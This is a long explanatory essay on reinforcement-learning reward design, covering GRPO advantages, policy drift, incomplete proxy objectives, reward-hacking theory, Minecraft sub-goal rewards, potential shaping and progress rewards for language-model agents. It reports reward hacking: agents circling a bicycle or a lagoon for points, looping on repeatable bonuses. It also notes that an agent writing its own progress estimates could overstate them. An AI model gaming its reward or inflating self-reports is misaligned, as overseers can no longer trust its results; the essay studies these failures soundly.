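The parcel robot could learn this way, with a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure. If it delivers the parcel in two of four attempts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If the robot closed the door on the first delivery and left it open on the second, both deliveries get the same advantage of +1, so the update doesn't favour closing the door, even though the residents would prefer it.

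Suppose instead that only one attempt in the group succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then strongly reinforces everything the robot did on the successful attempt, including whether it happened to close the door or leave it open. These chance effects tend to cancel out over many groups, but a training run has a limited number of groups, and the early effects influence what the robot tries later.

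When all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) points out that learning then stalls. A robot that always delivers its parcel gets no further correction from that task, even if it leaves the door open every time.

### Drift and starting habits

Equal rewards don't mean that behaviour stays put. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, worked out how a form of policy gradient changes the choice between two actions. If x is the probability of the first action, α the size of each update and r₁ and r₂ the average rewards, the main part of the expected change is

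α x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂)

The two physicists call this selection, by analogy with competing genotypes in a population. For the robot with discounted rewards, r₁ − r₂ is −0.656, and selection steadily removes door-closing. If the rewards are equal, the selection term is zero, and two smaller effects of order α² remain: a random wandering of the policy and a slight push away from always doing the same thing. They come from noise in the rewards and errors in the baseline. For example, if both routes earn 10 but the baseline is 8, each update makes the route the robot has just taken more likely. If the robot happens to leave the door open several times in a row, it becomes more likely to do so again.

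Behaviour also drifts because the agent uses the same parameters in different situations. An update that makes the robot hurry along corridors may also make it hurry past doors, even in a building where closing them takes no extra time. Such side effects could equally be helpful, and no one can predict from the reward function alone which kind will occur.

When the reward does little to separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, the agent's habits before training become important. Many designers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) proves that under such a penalty, the probability each correct answer gains is proportional to the probability it had at the start. Suppose that a robot initially delivers the parcel and leaves the door open 45% of the time, delivers it and closes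 the door 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training removes the failures, open-door deliveries rise to 90% and closed-door deliveries to 10%, so the ratio between them is still nine to one.

The same mathematics shows how a small cost can overturn a good habit. At the optimum, the odds of one route against another are the starting odds multiplied by

exp(difference in return / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take a robot that starts out closing the door nine times in ten. If both routes earn the same, it still does so after training, whatever β is. If closing the door costs 0.656 and β is 1, the rate falls to 82%. With β at 0.1 it falls to about 1%. A strong penalty can therefore protect considerate habits that reduce the reward, but it also holds back improvement at the main goal. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version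 of the model every 400 steps, so the starting habits had little protection.

Without any such penalty, a head start may grow. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse GRPO with two kinds of correct answer that have probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each update is

η × A⁺ × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer and K the number of attempts in a group. The reason is that the model produces the commoner kind more often, so it gets more of the reinforcement. With 16 attempts, a kind of answer with probability 0.3 appears about 4.8 times on average and one with probability 0.1 about 1.6 times. All these answers get an equal push, so the leader extends its lead. Lochab and colleagues compare this to an urn from which someone repeatedly draws balls and adds more of whatever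 colours come out.

Lochab and colleagues checked the argument with a tiny policy that had three correct outputs. The output that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When all three started with equal probability, one still came to dominate, and chance decided which. A behaviour that becomes rare has few chances to recover, since one that occurs in 1% of attempts appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. They call the loss irreversible, which is right for their tiny policy but probably too strong for a large network, where updates to other behaviour could bring the lost one back. The gap between equally rewarded behaviours also widens only when some attempts in the group fail, because A⁺ is zero when every attempt succeeds. Much of the shift towards one behaviour therefore happens while the agent is still learning its main task.

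The effect also appears in real language models. Lochab and colleagues added a term to GRPO that favours spreading probability evenly over correct answers. On problems from a mathematics competition, the share of expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution rose from 15% to 22%. One of the three models was almost as accurate on its first attempt as it was with ordinary GRPO (33.9% against 34.1%, averaged over five tests), while the smallest lost two points. Ordinary GRPO had therefore reduced variety even where a model could have kept it with almost no loss of accuracy. These experiments concern methods of solving equations, not consideration for other people, but the argument depends only on the answers earning equal reward.

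### When wanted things compete for resources

An agent may learn a wanted behaviour by luck if the behaviour doesn't affect its reward, but this is less likely if the behaviour competes with the reward for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how bad the outcome can be when there is such competition. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited and increasing any attribute uses some of them. The designers give a robot a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want but includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world in small steps towards the highest proxy score that the resources allow.

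One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, which gives a utility of 20. The designers find revenue and engagement easier to measure, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy.

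Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. One path it might take is this:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Utility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources, and everyone gains. Then it takes resources from diversity and well-being. This is worthwhile for a while, but the last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy and leaves people 1.86 worse off. Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

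The first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy score, so the robot wouldn't have settled there.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is not. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays in the set. Then, for any u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leads to utility of u or less, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if any of these sets is not compact, the guarantee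 fails for some proxy.

Compactness ensures that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can take a little from an attribute missing from the proxy and add a little to one in the proxy, which gives a higher score than any acceptable state has. A robot that keeps approaching the maximum score must therefore leave the acceptable states.

Without compactness, disaster isn't guaranteed. Suppose utility is the sum of the attributes and can't exceed 100. The robot can then exchange diversity for an equal amount of revenue forever without lowering utility. The guarantee depends on exchanges getting worse as they go on, because extra revenue matters less and less or takes more and more diversity to obtain. Exchanges often do get worse in practice. For example, people with no sleep would give up a lot of income for an hour of it.

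The outcome in the recommendation example is milder than those in the theorem it introduces. The constraint squares each amount, so negative amounts use up resources too. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and utility settles at 14.1. Outcomes can become arbitrarily bad only if a missing attribute can fall very far and keeps releasing resources as it falls.

The model also assumes that more of every attribute takes resources from the others. This excludes the trailing arm that closes the door without using extra resources, and the dog that makes closing it worthwhile. The theorems therefore cover only behaviour that takes resources from something else, and they don't imply that an agent will lose every behaviour its reward leaves out. They also assume that the robot optimises completely. In the table, a system that stopped at the third row would have served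 people perfectly, but its designers couldn't have known from the proxy score to stop it there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also avoid the result by updating the proxy as the world changes, or by making the robot leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged. In the example, a system that had to keep diversity and well-being at 6 would stop at the second row, with a utility of 19.5.

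### When is an incomplete reward safe to optimise?

If no designer can list everything people want, it would help to know which omissions are harmless. Under the strict test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward.

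In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking. Roughly, a designer can leave tasks out of the proxy if their combined value to the owner is no more than that of any single task included.

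An unhackable proxy reward can still leave out something the owner wants. The second robot can earn the full proxy reward by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, without ever entering the kitchen. The test rules out competition, in which a higher proxy score makes things worse for the owner, but not indifference, in which the proxy gives no reward for something the owner wants.

The protection also disappears once the robot may act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, half of the time, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.4, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. More generally, the main theorem shows that if the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every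 policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction in which changing those frequencies raises return fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This holds even among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because their behaviour can still vary slightly.

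Skalse and colleagues argued that some useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite, such as all those that never randomise. They imagine changing the true reward gradually until two policies swap places in its ranking. Just before the swap the two are tied, and the reward function at that point is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this proof. If the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line, a reward can rank them only in one order, in the reverse order or all equally, so there is no useful proxy in between. The result holds once that case is excluded.

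Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a stand-in for people's broader values. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean an agent will do harm. Their definition counts any pair of policies that the reward and those values rank in opposite order, including policies that no training run would ever find. One harmless example is a robot that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty, which people would prefer to a robot that just washes them, even though it earns less dishwashing reward.

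Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of a hackable proxy that fits realistic cases better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and a reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

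To apply this comparison with a reference policy to the parcel robot, suppose that it closed every door before training and that residents value a closed door as much as 1 unit of return. Its behaviour was then worth 5.905 + 1 = 6.905 to them, and training on the task reward reduces this to 6.561. If a closed door is worth only 0.5, training raises the value from 6.405 to 6.561, so the residents are better off with the faster robot even though it leaves doors open. Losing a wanted behaviour makes people worse off only if they value it more than the return the agent gains by dropping it, which is 0.656 here.

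### Workers paid for part of their job

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder for the worker, raising the reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

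The two economists showed that in such cases a fixed wage can be better than any performance bonus, even if the employer can measure one task very accurately. A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride. They also suggested dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. If two tasks support each other, a bonus for one can increase effort on both, much as the dog's presence leads the robot to close doors so that it can deliver faster.

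The comparison with reinforcement learning has limits. An agent on a fixed wage, which gets the same reward whatever it does, has no incentive to learn its main task. The nearest equivalent is to weaken the incentive, for example with a large penalty for departing from the starting policy. Like a fixed wage, this works only as well as the agent's existing habits allow. A language model trained on the writing of considerate people may have quite good habits, but a robot that starts from random movements has none worth preserving.

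### Experiments with a hidden score

To test whether trained agents behave this way, researchers need both the reward that the agent learns from and a hidden score, which measures what people want and which the agent never receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and colleagues, describes a set of small worlds that have both. In one of them, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent gains reward for reaching the goal and loses some for every step, and the hidden score also penalises a stuck box. Two standard deep learning agents of the time learned to collect the reward but did poorly on the hidden score.

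This example works like the discounted parcel robot, but with a negative reward for each step instead of a discount factor. The result was largely predictable, because the designers had made the unwanted route optimal, but the experiment provided a way to test remedies. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) used worlds of this type to compare penalties for side effects, including one for making states unreachable that the agent could otherwise have reached. Such a penalty favours the longer route past the box. They also found that badly designed penalties create new problems, such as agents that interfere with changes they did not cause.

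*SafeLife 1.0*, by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley (2019), tested agents in larger worlds that were not designed around a single dilemma. Its levels are based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. Agents earned reward for tasks such as building or removing patterns, and the researchers separately measured how much the agents disturbed other patterns. The trained agents did their tasks well but caused a lot of damage. Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli (2020) then added a penalty for changes in the agent's ability to pursue a second, randomly generated goal. Their agents still completed the tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

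Not every incomplete reward led to harm in such tests. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The researchers chose the proxies, so this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary projects go wrong. The result fits the theory that the outcome depends on whether performing the missing behaviour would reduce the agent's reward and on how far training goes.

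Penalties for side effects mainly protect things that already exist, such as a movable box or a living pattern. They do little to encourage behaviour that an agent has to add, such as writing a clear explanation or asking what an ambiguous instruction means, because an agent that does neither may still leave everything around it undisturbed. This added behaviour matters more for language-model agents that work with people.

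## Why do agents miss sub-goals that would help them?

An agent can also fail to learn behaviour that would earn it more reward. The parcel robot in the building with the dog earns more reward if it shuts the door, but it can't learn this if it never shuts the door, and it may not learn it from only a few tries.

### Rewards that almost never arrive

Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and an untrained agent has a 1 in 4 chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the agent earns reward only for completing the task, an attempt with nine correct actions scores the same as an attempt with none. A reward this rare is called sparse. The policy gradient multiplies each update by the return, so an attempt that earns no reward doesn't change the agent. With GRPO in groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 65,000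 would contain a success, and the agent would learn nothing from the others.

One extra reward at the halfway point can cut the number of attempts needed from about a million to about two thousand. The agent gets the first five actions right about once in 1,024 attempts. If it then repeats them reliably, it needs roughly another 1,024 attempts to find the rest. Better starting habits can help even more. An agent that starts with a 1 in 2 chance of getting each action right completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts, without any extra reward.

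A reward can come late without being rare. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, so even two beginners produce a useful signal. The Dota 2 agent rewarded only for winning had the same advantage. A beginner that always scores zero gets no such signal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play for 40 days. The program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones it had found.

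### Telling which action helped

Even when rewards arrive, the agent has to work out which actions earned them. Shutting the door always earns the robot 5.905, while leaving it open earns 6.561 if the dog stays in and 5.314 if it gets out. If the dog gets out 80% of the time, leaving the door open earns 5.564 on average. The robot needs about nine open-door deliveries before the difference between that average and 5.905 is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from luck.

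If the dog gets out 54% of the time, shutting the door is still the better choice, but only by 0.017. The robot would then need about 5,300 open-door deliveries to reach the same threshold. The dog is the only source of randomness in this example, but in a longer task hundreds of other choices also affect the return, and each makes the door's effect harder to see.

### Settling for something that works

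Now suppose the dog always gets out, so shutting the door is clearly better. Early in training, the robot happened to make several deliveries with the door open, and it now shuts the door only once in a thousand trips. Fabbricatore and Palyulin derived a formula for a choice between two actions, in which the push towards the better action is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the current probability of choosing that action. This factor is 0.25 when the robot shuts the door half the time, but about 0.001 when it shuts the door once in a thousand trips. The push is therefore 250 times weaker, even though the benefit of shutting the door is the same.

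That robot would eventually learn to shut the door. Learning is harder if shutting the door takes several actions that are useless on their own. A robot that stops at the door but doesn't push it arrives later and gets less reward, so training discourages stopping, even though the robot must stop before it can push. Its policy is called a local optimum because every small change to it lowers the reward and only a larger change would raise it. Since the robot delivers every parcel, its designers may not notice that it could do better.

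### The long way to a diamond

The video game Minecraft has become a standard test of these problems. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron smelted in a furnace. Mining the iron ore takes a stone pickaxe, and mining the stone takes a wooden pickaxe, which is made from wood at a crafting table. Each of these items is a required sub-goal. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second.

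*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that played a video game with a simulated mouse and keyboard, as people do. To collect one log while already facing a tree, it had to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. A random agent that presses the button half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion. OpenAI's main training run had 16.8 billion frames, enough for only about 280 million such attempts.

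OpenAI therefore did two things to help. It first trained the agent to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, and it then rewarded the agent for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used no human data but earned a similar set of rewards:

| Item | VPT: reward for each (number rewarded) | DreamerV3: reward for the first |
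|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 (8) | 1 |
| Plank | 1/20 (20) | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 (16) | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 (11) | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 (5) | none |
| Torch | 1/8 (16) | none |
| Iron ore | 4/3 (3) | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 (3) | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 (no limit) | 1 |
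| Diamond pickaxe | 8 (no limit) | none |

Even with all these rewards, an OpenAI agent that started from random behaviour never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which was easy but inefficient and didn't help it make further progress. An agent that had first imitated the videos learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but not how to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think this agent was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials.

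The most successful version was given extra training in imitating the opening minutes of the game before reinforcement learning began. In ten-minute episodes, it made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found diamonds almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. People with the same goal did these things 57%, 15% and 12% of the time.

This version also depended on a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. Without the penalty, it learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. This is probably because, while training improved its wood-chopping, the agent forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn it any reward. An agent can therefore lose a helpful skill it already has because the skill becomes useful too late.

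The rewards for intermediate items had side effects too. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table to make a stone pickaxe, so earning the cobblestone reward this way makes the next reward harder to get. OpenAI also rewarded coal and torches, expecting the agent to burn the coal as fuel and use the torches for light. The agent rarely did either, since it earned these rewards for obtaining the items and not for using them.

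DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises on those predictions. In each of its ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three other algorithms trained with the same rewards found none. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its half-hour episodes.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*, explains that the agent also played an easier version of the game. Crafting an item took a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual. The researchers considered it infeasible for an agent that chooses its actions partly at random to learn to hold a button down for hundreds of steps, so they removed one of the hardest sub-goals.

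DreamerV3 depended heavily on the intermediate rewards because its discount factor was 0.997. At that rate, a reward 24,000 steps away is worth about 5 × 10⁻³² of its undiscounted value. If the diamond had been the only reward, an agent at the start of an episode would have had practically no incentive to chop down a tree.

Later in 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went back to the full mouse-and-keyboard controls in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. It got even more help with sub-goals than the earlier agents, because the researchers defined 20 tasks with a separate reward for each and told the agent during the test which task to do next.

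None of these three agents learned the whole path to diamonds from a reward for diamonds alone, but they did learn unrewarded steps between more closely spaced rewards. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, for example, and DreamerV3 earned a reward only for the first, so it had to learn to collect the rest. OpenAI's agent learned to explore caves, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier and burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Agents seem able to learn unrewarded sub-goals like these when the next reward is close enough, as it was here because of where people had placed the rewards.

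### Extra reward that leaves the goal alone

Intermediate rewards raise the question of how to guide an agent without changing what it is trying to achieve. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered it in 1999 with a theorem about potential shaping, the extra reward based on a number Φ, or potential, for each state:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and Φ is 0 at its end, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

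[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on to the end. This telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

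For the parcel robot, suppose a designer sets Φ to 10 while the door is shut and 0 otherwise. That is as much as the robot earns for a delivery. The robot shuts the door at step 2 and delivers the parcel at step 5:

| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 2: shuts the door | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 7.290 |
| 3: drives on | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.729 |
| 4: drives on | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.656 |
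| 5: delivers the parcel | 0 − 10 = −10 | −5.905 |
| Total | | 0 |

The robot gains 9 points for shutting the door and then loses their full value by the time it arrives. Where there is no dog, both routes are worth the same as they were without shaping, and this would be true even with a potential of a thousand.

Shaping can still help a robot learn, because many algorithms update their estimates after each step rather than only at the end of the episode. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later result by Eric Wiewiora: a standard learner of this kind makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimate of each state's value were raised by Φ. Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. In the building with the dog, this guess is right and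 helps the robot discover sooner that it delivers faster with the door shut. If there is no dog, the guess is wrong, but the robot corrects it with enough experience.

A hint can also be badly designed. Okudo and Yamada found that raising the potential only in sub-goal states didn't work well. This may be because, under the formula, an agent loses the potential it gained as soon as it leaves such a state. In their method, the potential rises with each sub-goal the agent reaches and stays up afterwards. They asked people to name useful sub-goals, and agents using their method with these sub-goals learned faster than with any other method they tried, in two navigation tasks and one robot-arm task.

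Some algorithms get no benefit from such hints. In basic GRPO, all attempts in a group start in the same state, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the change. Designers who use GRPO this way must either credit individual steps or add rewards that change the totals by different amounts, and the theorem doesn't cover such rewards.

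### The price of a closed door

A designer who wants the door shut even where there is no dog has to change the objective. The simplest way is a one-off bonus b, which the robot earns for shutting the door at step 2 and doesn't lose later. Discounted by two steps, the bonus is worth 0.81b. Shutting the door costs the robot 0.656, so it becomes the better route only if

0.81b > 0.656, or b > 0.81

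(0.81 appears on both sides of this calculation by coincidence.) With a bonus of 0.5, the robot still leaves the door open. With a bonus of 1, it shuts the door and delivers the parcel one step later. The designer has then decided how much delay a closed door is worth. That may be the right decision, but it goes beyond helping the robot with its original task.

A repeatable bonus is more dangerous. Suppose the robot can open the door in one step, shut it in the next and collect b each time. Once it has shut the door for the first time, going on to deliver the parcel is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Opening and shutting the door forever is worth 0.81b / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.26b. If b is more than 1.71, the robot never delivers the parcel. The repeatable bonus therefore has the intended effect only when b is between 0.81 and 1.71, and a designer who picked 2 to be safe would have set it too high.

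A real agent did much the same in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained it to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap of a 20-metre circle, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away. At one point per metre of approach, the agent would earn about 40 points per lap without ever arriving. Potential shaping would have taken those points back on the second half of each lap.

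OpenAI found a similar problem in 2016 with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward and expected the agent to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

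DreamerV3 couldn't exploit its rewards in this way, because it earned each one only once per episode. OpenAI also limited the rewards in its Minecraft work, except those for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. These rewards still don't have the form the theorem requires, because the agent keeps them. But they conflict little with the main goal when nearly every rewarded item is needed for a diamond.

Some rewards that look careless also work well enough in practice. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a small strategy game with 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each valid attack. Three combat units earned more than a win, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may gain more from such behaviour than from winning. Yet their best agent beat every rival program they tested on the map where it had trained. They also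 recorded wins and losses separately and used these to choose the best of several training runs, so a run that only produced units was unlikely to be chosen.

### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same problem when they shop on a website or do a long series of household tasks and earn reward only at the end. Researchers listed the milestones for Minecraft in advance, but nobody can do that for every possible task. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent judge its own progress.

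Asking two existing models to estimate their progress before each action lowered their success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop. DeepSeek's rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. The rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the models first saw examples whose progress estimates had been written with knowledge of how the attempt ended, which makes it easier to judge whether a step helped.

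Their training method, RePro, uses this advantage of hindsight. The agent completes a task, learns whether it succeeded and then goes back over the attempt, giving each step t a progress estimate pₜ between 0 and 1. The extra reward for that step is

β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

where β sets its weight. An agent that moves from 20% to 45% gains 0.25β, and loses it again if a mistake takes it back to 20%. Smaller rewards encourage the agent's estimates during the task to match those it makes afterwards.

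The researchers compared RePro with training in which the agent also estimated its progress but earned reward only from the environment. The table shows average success rates late in training, with model sizes in billions of parameters. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

| Test and model size | Environment reward only | RePro | Gain in points |
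|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 76.1% | 8.98 |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 68.2% | 79.7% | 11.57 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 74.7% | 80.5% | 5.82 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 78.5% | 96.0% | 17.54 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 91.4% | 97.5% | 6.17 |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 74.1% | 81.6% | 7.58 |

Not all of this gain comes from hindsight. RePro first trains the agent to imitate examples that a stronger model has annotated. On WebShop, agents that had this training but no progress rewards reached peak success rates 4.7 to 6.6 percentage points below RePro's. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model did just as well (97.8%) with only a penalty for badly formatted answers added to its usual reward.

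The form of the progress reward also matters. The researchers tried rewarding each step with the agent's progress estimate itself, instead of the change in that estimate. On ALFWorld, this cut the 1.5-billion model's success rate by 12.86 points, to 65.6%, but raised the 7-billion model's rate by 5.23 points. The smaller model may have done worse because this reward favours lingering. An agent that reports 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% over five steps earns a total reward of 3, while one that stays at 80% for ten steps earns 8. If only changes count, staying at 80% earns nothing. Similarly, the bicycle would earn nothing by riding in a circle if it lost as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gained for moving towards it.

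RePro's reward resembles potential shaping, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it, because the agent keeps the reward for progress accumulated by the last step and its estimates depend on how the attempt turned out as well as on the current state. The agent also writes the estimates that determine its reward, so it could in principle get more reward by overstating its progress at the end. The WebShop results are somewhat reassuring. With RePro, the 3-billion model's estimates were on average 31.6 percentage points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, compared with 1.1 points without it. For the 1.5-billion model the gap was only 6.4 points, so its progress rewards were a much weaker sign of whether it was on the way to success.

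## Does success at a task show that the agent has mastered its parts?

An agent can complete a long task without learning every step, because something else may do some of the steps for it. The parcel robot in the airlock building can't deliver anything until the outer door shuts, but a perfect delivery record doesn't prove that the robot shuts doors. If a caretaker had walked behind it throughout its training and shut every door it left open, all the parcels would have arrived, and the robot would have learned only to wait at the inner door.

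Or suppose that nobody helped and the robot pushed the door shut each time, but every door in the training building had a red handle. It may have learned to push red things. Its record would be just as good as if it had learned to shut doors, but it might not shut a door with a blue handle.

An agent can succeed at a task without mastering every step. It may reach the result by a route that doesn't involve a given step, or it may rely on something that accompanied that step only in training. Neither problem is visible in the task reward during training, because the agent still earns the full reward.

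### Right answers from wrong steps

School mathematics is convenient for studying other routes because a program can check the answers and people can check the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on word problems for schoolchildren. One version started with five worked examples in its prompt, then learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, step by step. Each then made 96 attempts at every test problem and gave its most common answer. Human raters looked for mistakes in the steps for a sample of the correctly answered problems.

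| Version | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step | Sound solutions, as a share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Learned from written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% | 68.8% |

The last column follows from the other two. Comparing only the answers shows a gap of 1.2 percentage points, while the gap in sound solutions is 7.4 points. The ratings are noisy, though. The rates of faulty steps are 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters must call a step faulty, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

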